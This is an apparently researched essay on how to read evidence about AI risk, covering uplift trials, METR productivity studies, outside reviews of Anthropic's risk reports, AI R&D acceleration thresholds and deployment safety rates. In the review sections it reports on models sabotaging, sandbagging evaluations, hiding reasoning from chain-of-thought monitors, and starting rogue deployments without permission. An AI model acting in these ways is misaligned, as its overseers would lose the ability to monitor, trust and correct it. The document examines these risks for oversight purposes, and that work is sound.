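The trial also provides little evidence about experts, who could catch the errors that misled novices. It does not cover a complete weapons project either, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and simplified some of the work. Novices seem to gain much more from AI on questions answered at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

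The trial's models are also out of date. The newest came out in August 2025, partway through the trial, and developers have replaced them several times since. Newer models may have largely fixed some obstacles, such as wrong DNA sequences, but others, such as poor manual skill, may last longer. The trial is still a useful baseline, but readers can't infer from it how much Mythos 5.2 would help.

### Developers with and without AI

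*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (METR, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they already knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI use. Each developer worked under both conditions, as in a paired comparison of models, so differences in skill between developers mostly cancelled out.

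Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster. Self-reports of AI's benefits are common, including in AI companies' surveys of their own staff, and this result suggests that people can report a benefit when AI actually slowed them down.

The trial studied people who had worked on their projects for years, and they may gain less from an assistant than newcomers would. One participant, Domenic, worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser in JavaScript. Applying the 19% figure to a student writing a first app would be a mistake. The result is also limited to tools from February to June 2025.

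METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results, where a negative number means less time with AI:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

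Both of the newer intervals include zero, but the shift from 19% slower to 18% faster is larger than chance would usually produce.

METR nevertheless called the new data "very weak evidence" for the size of any increase in speed, and decided to redesign the study. More developers had declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

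Selection of this kind makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds two of the four because doing them by hand would be too tedious, the trial measures a saving of 12.5%. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside analysis, deliberately assumes large gains in the missing work and finds a speed-up of about 20%. This figure indicates how much selection could matter and is not a best guess.

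The time spent on one task is also hard to define, because some developers run several AI agents at once and do other work while they wait.

Other writers have misread the numbers. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, corrects posts that announced an 18% productivity boost, pointing out that METR considered the data too compromised to support that conclusion. Even if the figure were reliable, 18% less time per task would mean about 22% more tasks in the same time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, wrongly describes the returning developers' estimate as essentially unchanged. The size of the effect stayed about the same, but its direction reversed.

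METR is considering several new designs. Shorter trials with higher pay would mean fewer developers refuse to join, but would cost more. Giving everyone fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding some, but the tasks would be less realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would also prevent withholding, but more would refuse to join, and the comparison would be less precise because each developer would no longer be tested both with and without AI.

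Records of ordinary work avoid the refusals because nobody has to give up AI. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers. Their individual gains persisted, but the time spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer grew several times faster. A trial that stops measuring when a task is finished could miss these increases. But the records have no control group, so something other than AI may have caused the increases.

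### Uplift trials with 2026 models

No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory work of Hong and colleagues with 2026 models. The closest substitutes are trials in which people write plans. Anthropic ran two of these for Claude Mythos Preview, which it documented in April 2026: one on a virology protocol and one on catastrophic biological scenarios.

In the virology trial, participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for those with the older Opus 4.6, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of the card. Another summary gives 11.6 for a control group that had only the internet. No participant produced a complete protocol. In the second trial, no plan was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model's help.

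The gap between 4.3 and 11.6 suggests substantial uplift in planning, but readers would need the number of people in each group and a range to be confident of its size. Differences between models are less certain. Participants with Opus 4.5 made 5.6 errors, fewer than those with its successor, Opus 4.6, so a difference of one error may be mostly chance. Readers would also need to know whether the groups came from the same pool and worked at the same time, since a later group could have included better biologists.

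These trials measured written protocols. The 2025 laboratory trial showed that there can be a large gap between help on paper and success in the laboratory, so we can't use an improvement in written protocols to calculate how many viruses people would make.

### Experts who judge what they could have done alone

Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, includes another kind of evidence, from teams of experts who spent 16 hours on a scenario with the model's help. The scenarios concerned either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. Afterwards, 13 of 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5.

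The passages that thezvi quotes from the card mention no team that worked without the model. Unless the card describes a control group elsewhere, the figures are opinions about what would have happened. These experts had to imagine work they never did, and the developers in METR's study were wrong about the effect of AI even on work they had just finished.

The exercise still has some value. At eight working hours a day, 15 days is 7.5 times the 16 hours the teams had. METR's developers misjudged their time by a factor of about 1.5, and an error of that size would still leave the experts five times faster. But there is no particular reason to think the error here would be that small.

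The increase from 8.4 to 15 days is harder to interpret. If the scenarios, teams or graders changed between the two exercises, some of the increase may be unrelated to the model. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 falls below the CB-2 threshold, but complains that nobody knows how high the number would have had to be to cross it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, which supports the decision better than the time estimates do.

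An earlier exercise, with Mythos 5.1, did compare specialists with generalists. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, tried to protect crops against an imaginary engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. The specialists did only slightly better, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercise agreed that generalists could largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario.

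However, all five teams had the model. If generalists would have come just as close to specialists without it, the narrow gap is not evidence of any effect of AI. To show that the model closes the gap, a study would need to test specialists and generalists both with and without it, using more than two or three teams of each. Seven of nine participants thought the task was impossible without the model, but no team attempted it that way.

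Individual ratings are even less reliable. Three chemistry experts scored the help they got from Mythos 5.1 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a 0. An average of such scores depends heavily on who is on the panel. Ratings of two models by the same people are more informative, because each rater's strictness affects both scores. The biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model as equal or lower.

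Developers have good reasons not to run a full trial for every release. The laboratory trial took eight weeks and its results appeared six months later, while Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and 5.2 only about two months apart. But the expert exercises last just 16 hours, so adding a few teams without the model would not delay a release much. Anthropic could also reuse those teams' results for later models if it kept the scenario and grading the same.

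### What a published comparison must disclose

A reader needs the following to interpret a comparison:

- **The two sides.** This means the exact models, dates, settings and safeguards, and what the control group could use. "Without AI" may mean with a search engine or with nothing.
- **The tasks.** The report should state whether both sides did the same ones and, if they did, how often only one side succeeded.
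- **The people.** Readers need to know their experience, how the organisers assigned them to groups, and how many in each group refused, left or withheld work.
- **The planned outcome.** The developer should name the main measure before the trial, ideally in a public register, and list the other measures it tried.
- **The result.** This includes the raw figures for both sides, an interval for the difference, and the smallest difference that the trial had a good chance of detecting.

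The last item matters most when a company claims that a new model is no more dangerous than an old one. A small or noisy test is less likely to find a significant difference, so developers benefit from poor testing if they treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. They should instead state in advance the largest increase in danger they would accept, then show that the whole interval lies below it. The result of the trial by Hong and colleagues would have met a limit of three times the original completion rate but not a limit of twice that rate.

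## Outside reviews of confidential evidence

Readers often can't judge a comparison because the developer considers the necessary details too sensitive to publish. Some companies now show this material to an outside evaluator, who publishes a judgement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for keeping evidence from the public. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can tell readers whether it supports the company's conclusion. Readers then have to trust the evaluator, so they need to know what the evaluator saw and what the company could remove from the review.

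### The pilot review of October 2025

In its pilot risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low but considered some of the reasoning overconfident. METR thought a model might learn to act on bad aims without ever writing them down, which Anthropic's tests could miss.

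Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's stress-testing team and data from earlier tests. METR then asked the company to confirm a checklist of assumptions, including that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability related to the capability thresholds and that the model had never tried to do badly on an evaluation. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

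METR also wanted to check the answers with employees who had not seen them. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack and let METR contact other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's. One interview is a weak check, and METR acknowledged that its methods would not work against a developer that tried to game the review.

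The review produced one important correction. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to keep suspicious reasoning out of the text that monitors read. METR asked for details, which an outsider with only the public version would have had no reason to do. Anthropic then looked again, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

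METR also judged the redactions by four tests:

- Scope: what kinds of information did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- Justification: do the publicly stated reasons apply to what it removed?
- Balance: does the company's interest in secrecy outweigh the public's interest in knowing?
- Materiality: do any of METR's disagreements with the report depend on the missing passages?

The redactions were relatively small, and METR found them justified on balance. It recommended summarising the redacted material on how Anthropic had ruled out dramatic differences in ability between models, and Anthropic added some of this information. METR's objections fell from 6 significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft to 3 significant and 9 minor. This was partly because Anthropic addressed some of them before publication, so a final review can look milder than the evaluator's first reaction.

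### A sound conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR (2026) handled this problem better in a review published in May 2026. It examined the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued there that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR published one review of the section as it first received it and another of the revised version, and recommended that people read the first review.

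The original review was much harsher than the pilot. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before fully automating it.

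METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests since the release suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. This is reasonable evidence about a model that many people had used for months. But it was not available when Anthropic released the model, so it can't show that the company had good grounds for its confidence at the time.

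METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* has no remaining complaints about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it still recommends a better survey with a bigger sample. Both versions are public, so readers can see that Anthropic improved its presentation only after METR objected.

### Four companies in one report

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and confidential information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what confidential information METR could disclose. METR drew on these private reports to write a public report on all four companies.

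METR examined rogue deployments, in which AI agents run without human knowledge or permission. It judged that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but could not make them highly robust against security measures. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

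The report opens with a statement about redactions, in which METR writes that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. This helps readers tell whether a conclusion depends on something they can't see. However, METR decides what counts as important, and it acknowledges that it didn't qualify the statement for some interesting supporting details that the companies removed.

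Each company could also withdraw silently at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst findings had left, the public would have seen a report on the other four without knowing that any were missing, and the industry would have looked safer than it was. There is no sign that this happened, but readers can't rule it out. The option to withdraw probably helped persuade companies to join a pilot, and METR deserves credit for disclosing it. In a regular accountability system, the evaluator should at least name every company that starts.

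### How fast Anthropic's models improve

The most consequential of these reviews so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR examined whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI, which could make dangerous abilities appear suddenly. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

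The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so at the low end the choice of method matters more than the error the interval covers. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR explained this gap by suggesting that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

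METR also made an overall judgement using the confidential evidence. Most staff on the project thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to the German translation of the report in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi calls this range a confidence interval, but METR attached no probability to it. The range is wider than the statistical interval because it also reflects doubts about the index itself. For example, the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

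Outsiders can't easily repeat the calculation, because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of them finished training between July and October. The system card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had put the figure at 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the unreleased models. thezvi adds that someone could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and has otherwise continued at its old pace. The case for a sustained acceleration therefore depends heavily on data that only Anthropic and METR have seen.

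METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, though other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. This calculation is only an illustration because the 80% guess is so uncertain.

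Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate in informal Slack polls, where users of the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average as they would have been without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Such self-reports can also be wrong, as in METR's trial of software developers, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

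Even if the staff were right about their own tasks, the company could be progressing only about twice as fast. Suppose AI makes half of the work in a research project 12 times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to run. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of the original time, so it goes 1.8 times as fast.

### What Anthropic removed and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November report. METR could publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative for these conclusions". METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing the redacted information.

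METR acknowledged that much of the unpublished evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together. The public can't assess this evidence, compare it with other evidence or reach its own conclusions, so METR wrote that people have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such important questions.

The missing evidence matters most for the forecast. METR found no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. However, it is not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. An outside expert who thinks a shortage of data will soon slow progress can't tell whether METR considered the same argument.

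Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, gave a fuller defence in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drives the acceleration would reveal commercial secrets and show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also promised a report in the coming weeks with Anthropic's own analysis and where the company stands under its safety framework.

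The roadmap argument is strong for training methods but weaker for estimates of speed, since a rival can't copy a method from a growth rate. Yet NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Rounded figures might have protected most of the same secrets. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and outsiders can't tell which redactions protect safety and which protect only its commercial position. Labelling each redaction with its reason, and letting METR comment on whether the reason applied, would reduce this problem with little downside.

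### Reading a range against a threshold

The estimate matters in practice because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the version that took effect in July. The threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that the automation of AI research caused the increase, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

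In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but said it was "not yet" a doubling. The confidential version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

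In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report alone could not have known how close Anthropic was to that threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two", which seems clearly right.

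Whether an uncertain figure crosses a threshold depends on the decision rule as well as the data. A company could go by its best estimate. It could wait until the whole range lies above the threshold, which means using the lower bound. Or it could act unless the whole range lies below the threshold, which means using the upper bound. This table applies each rule to METR's two estimates, treating the ends of its subjective range as if they were formal bounds:

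| Rule for a threshold of 2 | Benchmark index: 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Overall judgement: about 2 (1.3 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate reaches 2 | Not crossed | Crossed, barely |
| Lower bound reaches 2 | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Upper bound reaches 2 | Crossed | Crossed |

The rules give different verdicts across a wide range of results. If the interval around the benchmark estimate always had the same proportions, the threshold would start to apply at a best estimate of about 1.4 under the upper-bound rule and about 2.5 under the lower-bound rule. A company that can choose its rule after seeing the data can therefore defend either verdict for any result in between.

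The rules also create different incentives. Under a lower-bound rule, a company with poor measurements can stay below the threshold for longer, because a wider range has a lower bottom. An upper-bound rule encourages precision, because a company with slow progress can show that it is below the threshold by measuring that progress more precisely. Using the best estimate is a compromise, but it ignores how uncertain the figure is. If the benchmark interval is a rough guide to the plausible values, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above 2, which the answer "not yet" does not convey.

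The upper bound is probably the most sensible choice for an early warning, because the purpose is to prepare before the danger arrives, and a false alarm mostly means adding safeguards too soon. The lower bound would suit a claim that a company wants credit for, such as having made its models safer. A developer should publish the rule it chooses before it publishes the results.

Two other details make this threshold harder to apply. First, the 1.9 is an average since October 2025. If the pace had risen steadily from 1.5 to 2.3 times the old rate over that period, the average would be 1.9, but the current rate would be well above 2. Second, METR's baseline is the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, while the framework's is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic once sustained a faster rate than METR's baseline, the same progress would be a smaller multiple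 of that faster rate.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks the company has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic stated in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The framework counts progress the company expects as well as progress it observes, so the company can meet the threshold before any measurement reaches 2. The filing is more cautious than the August report. The evidence may have changed, but companies also have legal reasons to warn investors about risks when they sell shares and commercial reasons to reassure customers when they release models.

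### Evaluators' dependence on access and money

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations. However, METR's *Featured Research* discloses that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided free tokens, the units in which companies charge for model use, and access to models. In the November assessment, METR used free tokens mostly for data analysis. These tokens are a modest benefit compared with a fee, and METR could presumably raise the money for them elsewhere, but it has no other source for the access.

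METR acknowledges in the Frontier Risk Report that its need for good relationships with companies influenced both the silent exit option and how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it avoided inviting obvious comparisons between companies. An evaluator should leave out indefensible claims anyway, but a buyer or regulator choosing between developers would want the comparisons.

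METR replies that it still stands by its conclusions, and it makes a similar argument about the companies' right to review drafts. Anthropic checked the 2025 pilot review before publication under a confidentiality agreement but made no changes. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the redactions in its GPT-5 evaluation covered details of the assurance checklist, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered company review reasonable for a document that was not meant to provide robust formal oversight.

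METR's record gives this defence some support. METR publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate, and it disputed the company's position on a threshold shortly before the share sale. thezvi also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the evaluators were not just confirming what they already believed. However, in all three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here, METR agreed with the company's overall conclusion on catastrophic risk. Those conclusions may well be correct, but the same pattern would appear if METR were willing to criticise details and reluctant to challenge a release.

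The terms of access are improving, at least at Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story from October, describes three tiers that the company is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio, on biological and chemical weapons) | A narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
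| Third (METR) | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

Under the third tier, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks and incidents. It can require only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what they cover. The November report came from a separate, earlier arrangement that gave Anthropic broader redaction rights, so it is not a test of the new terms.

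Anthropic still decides who gets into each tier. Its criteria exclude evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally, but an evaluator who works in its offices and on its hardware depends on it in some practical ways. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. These terms would make it harder for a company to delay or shape a bad review but would not stop it from choosing a more agreeable reviewer next time.

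Even fully independent reviewers would lack settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing AI companies is premature for this reason. Companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or reject, so a reviewer has to use judgement, and outsiders can't develop better standards from those judgements without seeing the evidence behind them. This is a good reason to publish more evidence than a mature field would need to. Confidential reviews still have value in the meantime, since METR found the chain-of-thought error and the 1.97 in material that Anthropic would not have published.

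## Rates and incidents from systems in use

Outside reviewers may spend a few weeks with a model, but millions of people use it after its release, often for things no tester thought to try. Records of this use show how often problems occur in practice, and they include failures that no test was designed to find. They are messier than test results because the developer doesn't choose the conditions and often never learns how an episode ended.

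Developers usually summarise these records as rates. To interpret a rate, a reader needs to know what counted as an event, how the developer detected events, what period the rate covers, and what the denominator is, such as the number of users, messages or miles. The reader also needs a base rate, which is how often the same thing happens without the AI system.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

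OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of serious mental distress. The percentages are tiny, but The Decoder multiplied them by roughly 800 million weekly users and got large numbers of people:

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
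| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

In each row, one percentage is a share of users and the other is a share of messages. Someone who sends one worrying message among 100 ordinary ones counts as a whole user but as only one message. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also includes implicit ones. heise online's *ChatGPT* reported the 0.15% of users as a share of conversations, and so gave a figure of 1.2 million conversations rather than 1.2 million people. The rows also shouldn't be added up, because some users show more than one sign.

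The measurement period matters too. The share of people showing suicidal signs, 0.15% in a week, would still be 0.15% over a year if they were the same people every week, but 7.8% if they were different people each week. The weekly figure doesn't show whether a small group is in lasting trouble or a much larger one is having brief crises.

Detection is probably the largest source of error. Suppose 700 of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users will flag 630 people correctly and 999 wrongly. The developer would then report a share of 0.16%, more than twice the true share of 0.07%. If engineers halved the false alarms, the reported share would fall to 0.11% even if the users had not changed.

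OpenAI makes a similar comparison with medical tests for rare conditions and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve. But the post doesn't give the detector's precision (the share of flagged conversations that are unsafe) or its recall (the share of unsafe conversations that it flags), so readers can't correct the estimates.

The post also gives no base rate for similar people who don't use ChatGPT. Some of the 1.2 million people would have had suicidal thoughts even if ChatGPT didn't exist, so the estimate isn't evidence that it makes things better or worse. The estimate does indicate how many people bad answers could harm, which is a good reason to publish it.

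OpenAI also estimated how much an update to GPT-5 had reduced answers that broke its guidelines, both in real use and on difficult test conversations. The reductions on the tests can be calculated from the scores it published:

| Area | Bad answers on the test | Reduction on the test | Estimated reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
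| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | 80% |

In two of the three areas, the test alone would have suggested a bigger improvement than OpenAI found in practice. The last column gives only relative changes, so it doesn't show how common bad answers still are. A 65% reduction could take their share from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. What counts as a bad answer is also uncertain, since the clinicians who rated answers for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

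### Fewer blocked requests

Claude Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, but neither Help Net Security nor Mediasat gives the share of requests that either version blocked.

If Fable 5.1 blocked 2% of requests, a user who makes 100 requests a day would have gone from two blocks a day to about one. If it blocked 0.02%, the same user would have gone from one block every 50 days to one every 111 days and might not have noticed. Biologists and security testers are probably blocked far more often than other users, so even the absolute average rate would be a poor guide to their experience.

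Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, while the total fell by 55%. If these were the only two kinds, cybersecurity made up about three quarters of the blocks on Fable 5.1, and the overall figure mostly reflects the change in cybersecurity blocks.

It is also unclear what Anthropic held constant. The figure covers its chat site and two other products, and a count of blocks would fall if the newer model received fewer or safer requests. Publishing blocks per 1,000 requests for each version and product would answer most of these questions without helping anyone bypass the filters.

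### The American crash-reporting order

Public reporting of safety rates is most developed for automated vehicles. In 2021 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), ordered certain companies to report crashes. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems, which are designed to do all the driving under certain conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A crash can be reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

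NHTSA narrowed the order from 16 June 2025. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the current rules:

- Companies have five days to report a crash that kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, a crash after which a vehicle needs towing also counts.
- They report other crashes of automated driving systems monthly if the property damage probably exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the automated vehicle struck something rather than being struck.

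NHTSA's new reporting rules mainly exclude minor crashes in which another driver bumps into the automated vehicle. They also end most duplicate reports of the same crash. A fall in reports after June 2025 could therefore be due entirely to the new rules.

The order doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they operate or how far these travel, so its data alone can't be used to calculate incident rates. Several organisations asked for changes to the order this year, but NHTSA decided in May to keep it as it is. NHTSA described the order as an early warning of defects, not a program for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and argued that adding mileage would change its focus and increase the burden on companies. That is a fair description of the order's purpose, but companies presumably know how far their own driverless fleets travel, so the extra burden seems small compared with the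 benefit. NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give supporters of mileage reporting another chance to ask for it.

Federal crash counts can be badly misleading without mileage. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, which relays a Reuters story from before Trump took office, states that Tesla had reported over 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal ones. Tesla also had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more crash data from them in real time. A manufacturer whose cars can't send such data may never hear about a crash unless the owner complains. The company with the most reported crashes could have the most dangerous system, the most cars or the best detection, and readers can't tell which from the federal counts.

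### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily. Waymo compares its crash rates with those of human drivers over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
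|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |

Waymo's charts include 95% intervals, which readers can estimate roughly from the published figures. The last row represents about three crashes, while the benchmark predicts about 50. A standard method for counts of rare events, which Waymo also uses, gives a range of 0.6 to 8.8 for the long-run average. The reduction could then be anywhere from 83% to 99%, ignoring errors in the benchmark. For crashes with any injury, the count is about 156 and the benchmark predicts 863, so the range is much narrower, at 79% to 85%.

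The difference varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo had 13 injury crashes at intersections, where the benchmark predicts 340, and 73 rear-end crashes, where it predicts 139. The reduction in rear-end crashes is smaller, perhaps because many of them are other drivers hitting a Waymo vehicle from behind, which its software can do little to prevent. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for every company that reports under the federal order with the mix for human drivers. Because it doesn't use mileage, it can't show whether a company crashes less often, but its results are consistent with Waymo's figures by crash type.

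Waymo updated its figures in September to cover 271 million miles, and claimed to have prevented 841 injury crashes. That figure is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the number of crashes that happened from the number the benchmark predicts. Waymo raises the benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. If it does this by dividing by 0.68, leaving out the correction would reduce the 841 to about 510, but the percentage reduction would fall only from 82% to 73%. The correction is reasonable, since Waymo has to report all its own injury crashes, but Waymo acknowledges that a national estimate of underreporting may not suit each city.

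### Matching the roads

A fair comparison of crash rates between self-driving cars and human drivers requires similar roads. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police records and mileage from the counties where it operates, limits the data to passenger vehicles, and excludes freeways. It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Location matters because the benchmark for injury crashes is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix. A company that drove mostly in San Francisco would look much worse compared with a national average than with local human drivers.

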